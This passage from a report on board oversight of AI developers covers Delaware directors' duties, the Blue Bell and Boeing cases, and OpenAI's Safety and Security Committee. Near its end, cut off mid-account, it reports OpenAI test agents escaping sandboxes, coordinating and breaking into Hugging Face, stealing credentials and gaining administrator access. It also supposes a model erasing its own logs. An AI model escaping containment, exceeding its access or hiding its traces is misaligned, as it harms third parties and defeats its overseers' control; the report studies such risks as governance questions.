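# Board oversight and periodic review of safety decisions at AI developers

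## What boards decide and what it means to review a safety decision

Board oversight of AI safety means that a company's directors supervise the decisions that make its models more or less dangerous. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, and the developer is the company that trains it. Developers decide when to start training a model, whether their own staff may use it, when to release it to the public and which safeguards to apply. A bad decision can harm people who are neither shareholders nor employees and have no say in the company's affairs.

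Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in SRF News' *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that hardly anyone currently controls such companies. Some governments have begun to legislate, but inside a company the board is still the first body with authority over the chief executive. Lawyers, companies and researchers disagree about whether the board is the right body to review safety-relevant decisions, meaning choices that change the risk a developer's models pose. They also disagree about how often anyone should review these decisions, and for whose benefit.

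### Directors, committees and managers

A board of directors is a small group with final authority over a corporation. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages the corporation's business itself or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document) places that power elsewhere. Shareholders vote on directors and on some large transactions. They have no right to run the business from day to day, according to a law textbook on Open Casebook, and every American state has an equivalent rule.

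In practice, directors decide the long-term plan and choose the chief executive and other senior executives, and they leave daily management to these officers. Directors also depend on the officers for information. Delaware law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. A director who votes on a new model will have read a report by people who work for the chief executive, but will seldom have tested the model herself.

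A board committee consists of one or more directors to whom the board assigns a task. The board can delegate almost all of its power to a committee, but the committee cannot change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or approve matters that the statute reserves for a shareholder vote. A safety committee may therefore have authority to stop a release or only to advise, depending on the resolution that created it.

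An independent director is one with no tie to the company that would sway their judgement. The stock exchange Nasdaq's *Text of the Proposed Rule Change* excludes executives, employees and anyone whose relationship with the company would, in the board's opinion, interfere with independent judgement. The board therefore decides doubtful cases itself. Exchange rules bind only listed companies, so a private company can use the term more loosely. Under Nasdaq's definition, Sam Altman could not be an independent director of OpenAI while he was its chief executive, regardless of his financial interests. In a podcast interview excerpted in the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, Toner alleged that Altman constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company, and did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

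Management's safety group consists of employees who test models, build safeguards and write recommendations. They know far more about a model than most directors do. They work under the chief executive, and sometimes under a manager who is also responsible for the product. For example, Mira Murati already led OpenAI's research, product and safety functions when the company named her interim chief executive (OpenAI, 2023).

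For a time, OpenAI mixed the two kinds of body. The Safety and Security Committee it announced in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) included four directors, one of them Altman, and five senior technical staff, among them the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. In Delaware, a committee that exercises the board's powers consists of directors, so a committee with five employees on it could hardly do more than advise, and its task was to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was also reviewing decisions for which he was responsible as chief executive. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman had left the committee.

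### What directors owe, and to whom

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to use power held on behalf of others carefully and loyally, either for their benefit or for a stated purpose. Directors of a Delaware corporation owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders. *The Delaware Way*, a state guide for the public, describes the duty's two parts.

The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. They must inform themselves of what is material and read critically what management gives them. A board fails in this duty if it approves the release of a model after ten minutes with a one-page summary, without opening the full test report in front of it. The directors may still avoid liability, because courts generally intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful fiduciary would do. A company's charter may also free its directors from paying any damages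 for careless decisions.

The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A director breaches it if she presses for an early release because her own start-up sells a product built on the model, and no charter can free her from liability for that. The duty also forbids directors to break the law for profit, and it requires them to make a good-faith effort to set up compliance policies and monitor whether senior managers follow them. Delaware courts have developed the duty of oversight from this last requirement.

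Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflicting interest in it and make it with due care and in good faith. For example, a board might study the test results, question the testers, hire an outside expert and then approve a release. If criminals later find a use for the model that nobody foresaw, the rule protects the directors. Delaware law is meant to protect them in such cases, on the reasoning that shareholders want boards to take honest risks. Outsiders who bear the risk might reason differently, but directors of an ordinary corporation do not owe them a fiduciary duty.

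Other legal forms widen or redirect the duty. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company intended to produce a public benefit, as defined in the Delaware Code's *§ 362. Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024). Its directors must balance shareholders' returns against that benefit and the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, under the Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024). In a trust, trustees hold property or powers for the good of others, called beneficiaries. In a purpose trust, trustees pursue a stated purpose rather than serve particular people.

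### The decisions, and how they go stale

Developers make safety-relevant decisions at six main points in a model's life. Each decision rests on assumptions about the model, its users or its surroundings, and those assumptions can fail while the decision stays in force.

1. Starting training. The developer commits computing power and chooses security measures on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. If the model turns out stronger than the forecast, security that would have been adequate for a weaker one may no longer keep thieves away from it. OpenAI's announcement of May 2024 shows how early this decision falls: the company had already begun training its next frontier model when it formed the committee that was to advise on safety.

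2. Judging whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, for instance in writing cyberattacks, at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. Testers can show that a model did something; they have a much harder time showing that it cannot. A finding of "below the threshold" may fail months later because users have found better ways to prompt the model or have connected it to new tools, with no change in the model itself.

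3. Using the model internally. Staff often put a model to work before the public sees it. Permission for twenty researchers to try it out may be perfectly sensible. It is a poor basis for letting hundreds of automated copies edit the company's own code, yet access can widen by small steps, none of which looks like a new decision.

4. Releasing it. The case for release usually counts on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Outsiders then have months to look for ways around them. Much depends on the form of release: a developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten a filter or withdraw the model, whereas one that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) cannot call back the copies.

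5. Restarting after an incident. A developer that has halted training or use must decide when the cause of the trouble is gone. Investigators may later find that they had the wrong cause. Or the repair holds for the model that failed and does nothing for its successor, which learns in a different setting.

6. Changing the safety framework. This is the developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and who decides. An amendment drafted with today's models in mind will govern next year's as well. A company may also relax a rule because competitors have no such rule, and then keep the relaxed version after the competitors have adopted one.

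All of these cases could have happened without anyone being careless. Under the business judgment rule, courts look at how directors made a decision, given the information they had at the time. In a safety review months later, reviewers have to ask whether the directors would make the same decision now. Directors can therefore pass the legal test and still have a model in use that they would no longer approve.

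### Scheduled and event-triggered review

A scheduled review is a re-examination on a date fixed in advance, whether or not anything has gone wrong. OpenAI's new committee began with one in 2024. It had 90 days to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards and was then to report to the full board, and the company was to publish an update on the recommendations it adopted. That deadline applied only once, whereas a standing schedule would repeat the review.

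An event-triggered review begins when a named event occurs, such as an accident, a security breach or a test result that shows a new capability. It depends on somebody noticing the event, recognising that it counts and telling the reviewers. Access that widens a little every week may never trigger a review. Reviews on fixed dates do not depend on anyone reporting an event, but they can come too late in a field where models change within months, or so often that directors stop reading closely.

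A board can require its approval before management acts, or it can review the decision afterwards. Advance approval lets directors refuse, but it causes delay and requires them to spend time understanding what they are approving. Later review is quicker for the company and gives directors evidence from use, but some harm may already have been done, and model weights cannot be recalled once published.

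According to Toner, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without its board's approval or knowledge. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her saying in May 2024 that the directors had learned of the launch from Twitter. She told SRF News that this happened because companies make decisions quickly under competitive pressure. If she is right, that pressure works most strongly against advance approval, because it causes the delay that executives want to avoid.

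### The dismissal at OpenAI in November 2023

The powers of AI boards became a public question on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which governed all the company's activities, dismissed Altman. OpenAI said in a statement that day that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Greg Brockman lost his position as chair of the board. The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to resign. Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement, and later testified, in a trial covered by CBS News, that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Late on 21 November the company announced an agreement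 in principle for Altman's return, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). Of the four directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him, and Altman and Taylor told the staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft, a major investor, would have a non-voting observer.

The evidence that OpenAI's earlier board dismissed Altman over a dangerous product is weak. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode, and the firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary of findings that OpenAI published in March 2024, the earlier board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or security. It had broad discretion to dismiss him, though his conduct did not oblige it to. It moved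 quickly, without a full inquiry, and did not expect to destabilise the company. The summary should be read with some caution because it is OpenAI's own, and the two directors who oversaw the review had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back.

Two of Altman's critics testified about his dismissal in a 2026 trial. Toner described a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight, CBS News reported. McCauley described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board exercised meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm while the stakes for AI safety were rising, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Their account bears on safety because directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a model is safe to release. The dismissal also showed that a clear legal power may have little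 practical effect. The board was entitled to dismiss Altman, but within five days his employees had made the decision impossible to sustain.

### Four views and three disputed questions

There are four competing views on who should review safety-relevant decisions. The first is that directors' existing duty of oversight is enough, provided that boards treat dangerous models as the central risk of the business. The second, reflected in OpenAI's structure, is that a board committee should review these decisions based only on the company's mission, without considering shareholders' returns. The third is that directors' independence depends on who appoints them, so at Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Supporters of the fourth view doubt that any company can be left to design its own supervision. They want the law to require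 review and outsiders to check it. Toner leans toward this view. She told SRF News that developers should have to disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and let independent examiners test whether they do what they claim.

Supporters of all four still have to settle how often reviewers should revisit a decision, to whom they owe their duty, and who can go to court or otherwise act if they neglect that duty.

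## The view that directors' existing duty of oversight is enough

Since 1996, Delaware's courts have held that a board must try to learn about the serious risks inside its company. Supporters of this view think the duty already covers dangerous AI models. A model that helps criminals attack a hospital can kill people, just as contaminated food or a faulty aircraft can, and the scandal can ruin the company that sold it. Directors who make no effort to learn about such dangers can be personally liable. On this view, a developer doesn't need a special trust or a committee bound to a mission, because the courts already expect boards to keep central safety risks on their agendas.

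### From Caremark to Stone v. Ritter

The duty is commonly named after *In re Caremark International*, a 1996 case about a health-care company. Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must judge in good faith whether the company's reporting system will bring the right information to directors in time. He left the system's level of detail to the board, since nobody can know everything that happens in a large company. Directors would be liable for harm they had not known about only if there was a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, repeated Allen's warning that such a claim may be the hardest in corporate law to win.

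Ten years after Caremark, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed Allen's rule and placed it under the duty of loyalty. Directors break the rule if they set up no reporting system or controls at all, or if they set up a system and then consciously fail to monitor it or respond to its warnings (red flags). Either way, the shareholder must show bad faith, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines as a sustained failure of oversight or a conscious disregard of red flags. A company's charter cannot excuse bad faith, because it is a form of disloyalty.

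The bank in Stone paid $50 million in fines after employees failed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, a federal law against money laundering. Its directors still won the case because they had approved compliance procedures, made particular staff responsible for them and received periodic reports. Matera (2026) observes in *Algorithmic Oversight* that Delaware's courts have always based the doctrine on information. A judge asks whether directors arranged to hear about a danger and responded to what they heard, so directors can pass the test even if the harm occurs.

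### Listeria at Blue Bell

*Marchand v. Barnhill* showed that a shareholder could meet this standard. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made almost only ice cream, recalled all its products in 2015 after an outbreak of the bacterium listeria killed three people. It shut down its plants, laid off over a third of its workforce and had to accept new investment that diluted existing shareholders. One of them, Jack Marchand, obtained minutes and other board records, then brought a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf.

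According to his complaint, inspectors had been finding dripping condensation and poor hygiene in the plants since 2009. Managers received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The board's minutes for 2014 mention sanitation once, in September, when an executive told the directors that an outside audit had gone well. The directors did not discuss listeria when they met on 19 February 2015, the same day the company took swabs at its Texas plant that tested positive. They first discussed the problem six days later, after a limited recall had begun, and left the response to management.

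Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, wrote that Blue Bell had no board committee responsible for food safety, that no rule required management to send the directors regular safety reports, and that the full board did not set aside part of its meetings for the subject, "for example either quarterly or biannually". The quarterly and twice-yearly intervals were only examples, but they are the strongest support in these cases for the claim that company law already expects boards to schedule discussions of safety.

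The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Strine was not persuaded, because the manuals and inspections showed that managers were following standard rules, but not that safety information reached the board. Managers at any company will mention operations at every board meeting, so if such briefings were enough, the duty would require almost nothing of directors. An AI developer could fail in the same way if it employed hundreds of testers and paid outside experts to attack its models, but had no rule requiring that their findings go to the directors.

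The 2019 ruling allowed the suit to continue on the assumption that Marchand's allegations were true, but did not find the directors liable. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* recounts that a committee of the board then investigated, decided to pursue the claims itself, and in 2024 handed them back to the estate of Marchand, who had died two years earlier. The trial in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist court for company law, ended in late March 2026, eleven years after the outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, though their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court. Blue Bell had settled a separate suit by other investors for $60 million in 2020 (Pusey, 2020, *Blue Bell Settles Investor Lawsuit for $60M*).

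### Clovis and Boeing

In *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019), the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders' claims proceed against the directors of a company developing a lung cancer drug. Clovis had submitted a protocol, the plan for its clinical trial, to the Food and Drug Administration. According to *Caremark Round II* (2019), a note by the law firm Goodwin, managers allegedly put the drug's approval at risk by not following the protocol. Zeberkiewicz and Greco's *In re Clovis* (2019) reports that the court read *Marchand* to mean that oversight "must be more rigorously exercised" where outside regulation governs a company's mission-critical operations. It adds that a shareholder who accuses a board of neglecting an existing compliance system must point to red flags.

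Boeing's case is closer to AI, because new software caused the harm. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn had to decide in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) whether shareholders could sue the directors. She relied on facts from their complaint, which a judge provisionally accepts at that stage.

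Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general. It received yearly updates on how the company managed compliance risks, but these did not cover airplane safety. From the development of the 737 MAX until regulators grounded it in 2019, the committee never mentioned the word "safety" or asked for a presentation on the aircraft's safety. A former director had said that the board had no tools to oversee safety.

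Zurn held that the shareholders had adequately alleged both forms of bad faith: that the directors completely failed to set up a reporting system for airplane safety, and that they decided to ignore a red flag. She dismissed the shareholders' claims against Boeing's officers and their challenge to the departing chief executive's pay. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*.

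Boeing also agreed to change its board. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, an account by the shareholders' lawyers, describes a commitment to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety. The chief aerospace safety officer and chief compliance officer would have to report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee, and different people would serve as chief executive and chair. An AI developer could adopt most of these terms before a disaster. But they came from a negotiated settlement, so Delaware law does not require other boards to adopt them.

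### Weak systems and business risks

The Blue Bell and Boeing claims survived because the shareholders alleged that the boards had done almost nothing. A board that does a little is much safer from such claims. Strine listed earlier suits that failed because the shareholders had to concede that some board-level system existed. One of them followed the deaths of General Motors customers. The company had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the court dismissed the shareholders' claim that it should have had a better one. An AI developer's board might likewise read a quarterly safety summary, written by the chief executive's staff, that leaves out how employees use an unreleased model. Directors who failed to notice the gap might be careless without having acted in bad faith.

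Judges will not accept an oversight system that exists only on paper. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* cites *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), in which the audit committee of Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric-vehicle parts, failed to act on years of warnings from its auditors. The court refused to let the committee's mere existence protect the directors. Directors therefore cannot rely on a committee that does not function, but a functioning committee's review can still fall well short of good.

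The duty to be informed is also narrower than a duty to reconsider. Under these cases, a board would not have to reopen its decision to release a model if no report contained a red flag.

The kind of risk also limits the duty of oversight. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), shareholders sued after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit). Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claim. He distinguished failing to monitor whether the company obeys the law from failing to foresee that lawful business will turn out badly. The business judgment rule protects directors who misjudge a lawful risk.

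A Stanford Law School post draws the same lesson from the SolarWinds case. In 2020, attackers corrupted the company's software updates and used them to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Shareholders accused the board of failing to oversee cybersecurity. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because the complaint contained no specific facts showing bad faith, and the state's Supreme Court affirmed. According to the post, Delaware's courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless they ignored red flags in bad faith or the company broke the law. If no law forbids the release of a model that criminals might misuse, a court could well treat the decision to release it as a business risk of this kind.

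These suits concern harm to the company. Zurn wrote that the primary victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but that corporate law recognises Boeing and its stockholders as another set of victims, and the suit concerned the second group's losses. For an ice cream maker, harm to the public and harm to the company largely coincide, because customers stop buying when the product makes people ill. The two coincide less for an AI developer whose model helps a stranger commit a crime that nobody can trace to it. Its directors could run a proper reporting system and still accept a danger that would cost the company little.

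The threat of personal liability may also be weaker than it sounds. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that at many other companies, insurers have paid to settle such claims.

### When the law makes a safety framework binding

A statute can turn AI safety from a business risk into a matter of legal compliance. Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to test each new model for its ability to write cyberattacks before employees may use it. Without a statute, a manager who skips the test breaks a company promise, and a shareholder would struggle to present this as more than a poor business decision. If a statute obliges the developer to follow its framework, skipping the test breaks the law. The board then faces a legal risk central to the company's business, and under Marchand it must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for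 reporting on that risk. A report that staff are skipping tests would be a red flag for the directors.

A Stanford Law School post makes this argument about California's SB 53, which requires covered developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to report to the state on risks from internal use. The post focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes how it improves itself. It advises a company's chief lawyer to present the safety of such systems to the board as a legal obligation. The more the record shows directors treating self-improvement as a way to work faster, the more the case will resemble SolarWinds.

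Directors who knowingly let the company break such a statute could face a separate claim. In an October 2026 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, Robert Rhee lists knowing violation of law as a form of bad faith distinct from failure of oversight. A shareholder who could prove that the directors approved skipping the test would not need to show that their reporting system was defective.

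A breach of SB 53 would not be enough to win an oversight case, because, as Stanford Law School warns, a developer's failure to report to the state does not automatically establish the directors' bad faith. Stanford finds bad faith where a board heard about the statute and ignored it, but not where the board's lawyers never mentioned it. This seems to reward directors for staying ignorant, but only up to a point, because under Marchand, making no effort to learn about a central legal risk is itself bad faith.

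A harder problem is that the developer writes the framework. If the developer promises only to "consider" test results, its managers can comply by considering them and then release the model whatever they show. The duty of oversight would then require directors to check that the managers had considered the results, but would give a court no ground to ask whether the release was safe.

### How lawyers apply the cases to AI developers

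Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026. Lawyers can therefore only forecast how courts would apply the duty of oversight to AI developers, and much of the forecast depends on whether judges would call model safety "mission critical", as Strine called food safety at Blue Bell.

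A Stanford Law School post calls this plausible for a company whose core product depends on self-improving AI. It acknowledges that Marchand involved immediate physical danger in a regulated industry, and that Delaware's courts have not automatically extended the reasoning to software. Large technology companies might add that AI is only one of their businesses. The post argues that a risk can still be central to a company with many products, especially if the same AI system maintains all of them. Boeing's case supports this argument, because Zurn treated airplane safety as mission critical even though the commercial aircraft division brought in only about 62% of the company's revenue in 2017.

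The law firm Akin argues in *Does AI Care About Caremark?* that patchwork operational oversight does not satisfy directors' duty of oversight, and that boards must look at AI risk across the whole enterprise. It also points out that AI regulation is too fragmented to give directors a legal minimum to aim for, such as the requirement that a listed company's audit committee have a charter and independent members. A careful board can therefore only guess what a judge would consider a reasonable system.

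Stanford Law School relies on a 2023 decision about McDonald's, in which the Court of Chancery held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their areas of responsibility and must bring red flags to the board. A developer's head of technology who learned that a model had begun to erase its own logs would therefore have to report it upwards. The decision strengthens the case for existing law where it is weakest, because directors depend on managers for information. However, an officer who keeps quiet can still leave directors unaware of a problem for months, and the threat of a later suit does not help people whom the model harms in the meantime.

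According to the Stanford post, the legal scholars Helleringer and Möslein go further and argue that directors who decide without available AI monitoring tools may one day breach their duty of care, because they will not have informed themselves properly. The post rightly treats this as an academic proposal, since no court has adopted it.

For boards that want to act now, a Stanford Law School post recommends a single set of documents on self-improving systems, covering how they work, what records they keep, which changes need human approval and how the company would respond to an incident. Management would update the documents as often as the board chose. Delaware law doesn't set an interval either.

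### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

This view matters most at developers that have neither a mission-bound committee like OpenAI's nor a trust like Anthropic's. These include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, as well as Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Stanford Law School says that almost all of the developers closest to self-improving AI are Delaware corporations, but the Delaware cases do not automatically bind a company incorporated in another state, whose directors answer to that state's law.

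Shareholders have already brought an oversight claim against Meta's directors and officers, though it concerned privacy. They sought $8 billion and accused the defendants of ignoring red flags about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. The trial began in July 2025 and ended in a settlement on its second day, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court*. So the judge never ruled on what a technology company's board must do to monitor such a risk.

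Internal safety councils review Google DeepMind's work. Under Marchand, the existence of these councils would not fulfill the duty of Alphabet's directors, just as Blue Bell's safety manuals did not fulfill the duty of its board. Fulfilling the duty depends on whether Alphabet's board routinely receives the councils' findings, including those that management would prefer to withhold.

Large American companies are increasingly making a board committee, such as the audit or governance committee, responsible for AI. Nearly half of the Fortune 100 have done so, according to Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026). Most of these companies use AI but do not train frontier models. Their committees review strategy and deployment as well as risk, so they could have little time left for safety.

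The White House Accord of September 2026 is more specific. Each company is to designate an independent board committee that oversees the reports of internal and external auditors and makes sure that managers fix the problems the auditors find. The National Law Review lists Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia as signatories, but not Microsoft. The accord is voluntary, and each company decides how its committee works and how the committee responds if an auditor finds a serious danger.

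Evidence that a company has set up such a committee would come from the committee's charter and, if the company is listed, from the proxy statement it sends shareholders before they vote, not from a signature. Going by the Delaware cases, the charter should name model safety, set how often the committee discusses it and require management to report. A charter that put an audit committee in charge of risk in general, without mentioning model safety, would repeat Boeing's arrangement before the crashes.

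## The view that a committee should answer to the mission alone: OpenAI

Directors who monitor a danger properly can still accept it for the sake of profit. OpenAI's structure forbids this by requiring its directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety or security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how the whole company handles these questions. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and they can stop a release.

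### Why the rule excludes shareholders

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the directors of a typical PBC have wide discretion over how much weight to give profit. Suppose testers want another month to find out whether a new model could help criminals attack hospitals, and the delay would cost $1 billion in sales. Directors of a typical PBC could decide in good faith that the month is too expensive. At OpenAI, the lost sales should not count, and the directors have to ask only whether humanity would be better off if the company waited.

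OpenAI accepted this rule in 2025 as a condition of restructuring, in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, considers it the most important concession the two officials obtained, partly because it excludes stockholders' financial interests from consideration.

The OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles separate from the company's founding documents, shows how far the mission could require directors to depart from shareholders' interests. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. An ordinary board could hardly defend such a decision to its shareholders. Not For Private Gain notes that the Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but that the company has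 given little sign of how it regards the commitment today.

Directors can still make commercial arguments under this rule by tying them to the mission. A director might argue that the company needs revenue to pay for research that serves the mission, or that a delay would let a less careful developer take the lead. OpenAI clearly feels pressure from competitors. In an essay of 30 November 2026, reported in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A director who sincerely believes that humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead can vote to move quickly without breaking the rule, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether the vote came from that belief or from an interest in the share price.

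The rule also depends on what the mission is. The California agreement refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, its legal founding document. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the 2025 filing no longer mentioned safety, but the directors' duty does not come from those filings.

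### From advisers to a committee that can delay a release

OpenAI formed the SSC six months after its earlier board dismissed Altman and he returned. Those events also set off the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, led the committee, which at first could only advise. Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, also sat on it. OpenAI added Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, in June 2024.

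OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024. Taylor and Altman left, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Company leaders were to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of every major model before release. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns. It would also receive regular reports on current and future models and on monitoring after release, and approve the company's framework for judging whether a model was ready. One of its early reviews covered o1, a model released that month.

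The committee received far more reports than Blue Bell's directors did, but its briefings still came from the people whose work it was reviewing.

The committee nearly lost its connection to the business soon afterwards. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to make the company a typical PBC, with an entirely separate nonprofit that would concentrate on philanthropy. Not For Private Gain, an earlier assessment, points out that this nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed for a different plan. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The SSC therefore has its present position partly because of the two attorneys general, who could have objected to the restructuring if OpenAI had refused.

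### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI signed a six-page memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a similar set of commitments the next day. The nonprofit Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, which gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, as well as power to remove them. After the restructuring, the Foundation owned only about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, according to Fortune. The Foundation keeps this control only as long as it holds the Class N stock, which its board may decide to give up.

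The PBC's certificate of incorporation contains the mission-only rule. When the PBC's directors and the members of the SSC deal with safety and security issues, the rule bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests or "any other interest." A director's private investments should therefore not influence these decisions either. The rule does not directly bind the engineers and managers who make most decisions before a board hears of them.

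The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit, but the PBC owns the models, so the memorandum requires the two to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. OpenAI has not published the contract, nor the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that sets out the committee's authority. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which actions need approval. A public release presumably does, but it is less clear whether managers need the committee's consent to start a training run or to let more employees use an unreleased model. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

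On paper, the committee has broad power to intervene. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds at which OpenAI's policy would stop it, so managers cannot overcome an objection just by showing that the model passed its tests.

As chair of the SSC, Kolter cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he may attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He receives everything that the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety and security. If managers do not tell the directors about a problem, he will not learn of it through these observer rights. Another clause gives the nonprofit reasonable access to the PBC's employees and technology without charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Kolter could use that clause to investigate, but he would first have to suspect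 that something was wrong.

Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have at least one director besides Kolter who served only the nonprofit. Directors on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each, so that they put the mission before private interests. Outside lawyers teach the course, but so does the PBC's chief compliance officer, who works for the company whose financial interests the directors are meant to resist.

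At least once a year, the PBC must also publish a report that demonstrates its progress towards the mission. The memorandum does not require the report to cover the SSC, or specify how often the committee must meet or when it must revisit a decision it has approved.

### Two formal requests for delay

When the attorneys general announced the agreements, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

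Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's suit challenging OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. According to the transcript cited by Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay of models twice. Many other times, he said, a model was delayed while the committee waited for information or more data it had requested before its final review. He said that the committee had met no pushback.

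Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than listen, and he was in a position to know. The informal delays may be the more telling part, since they suggest that directors read the reports closely enough to find gaps. But he did not say publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. He also spoke of requests, with which management apparently complied. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen what happens if the committee says no and the chief executive insists, which is the kind of conflict that the earlier board lost in November 2023.

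### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were being tested on their hacking ability inside sandboxes, computing environments that should have cut them off from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with software tools) found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

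Not For Private Gain assembled the dates from OpenAI's reports and press coverage:

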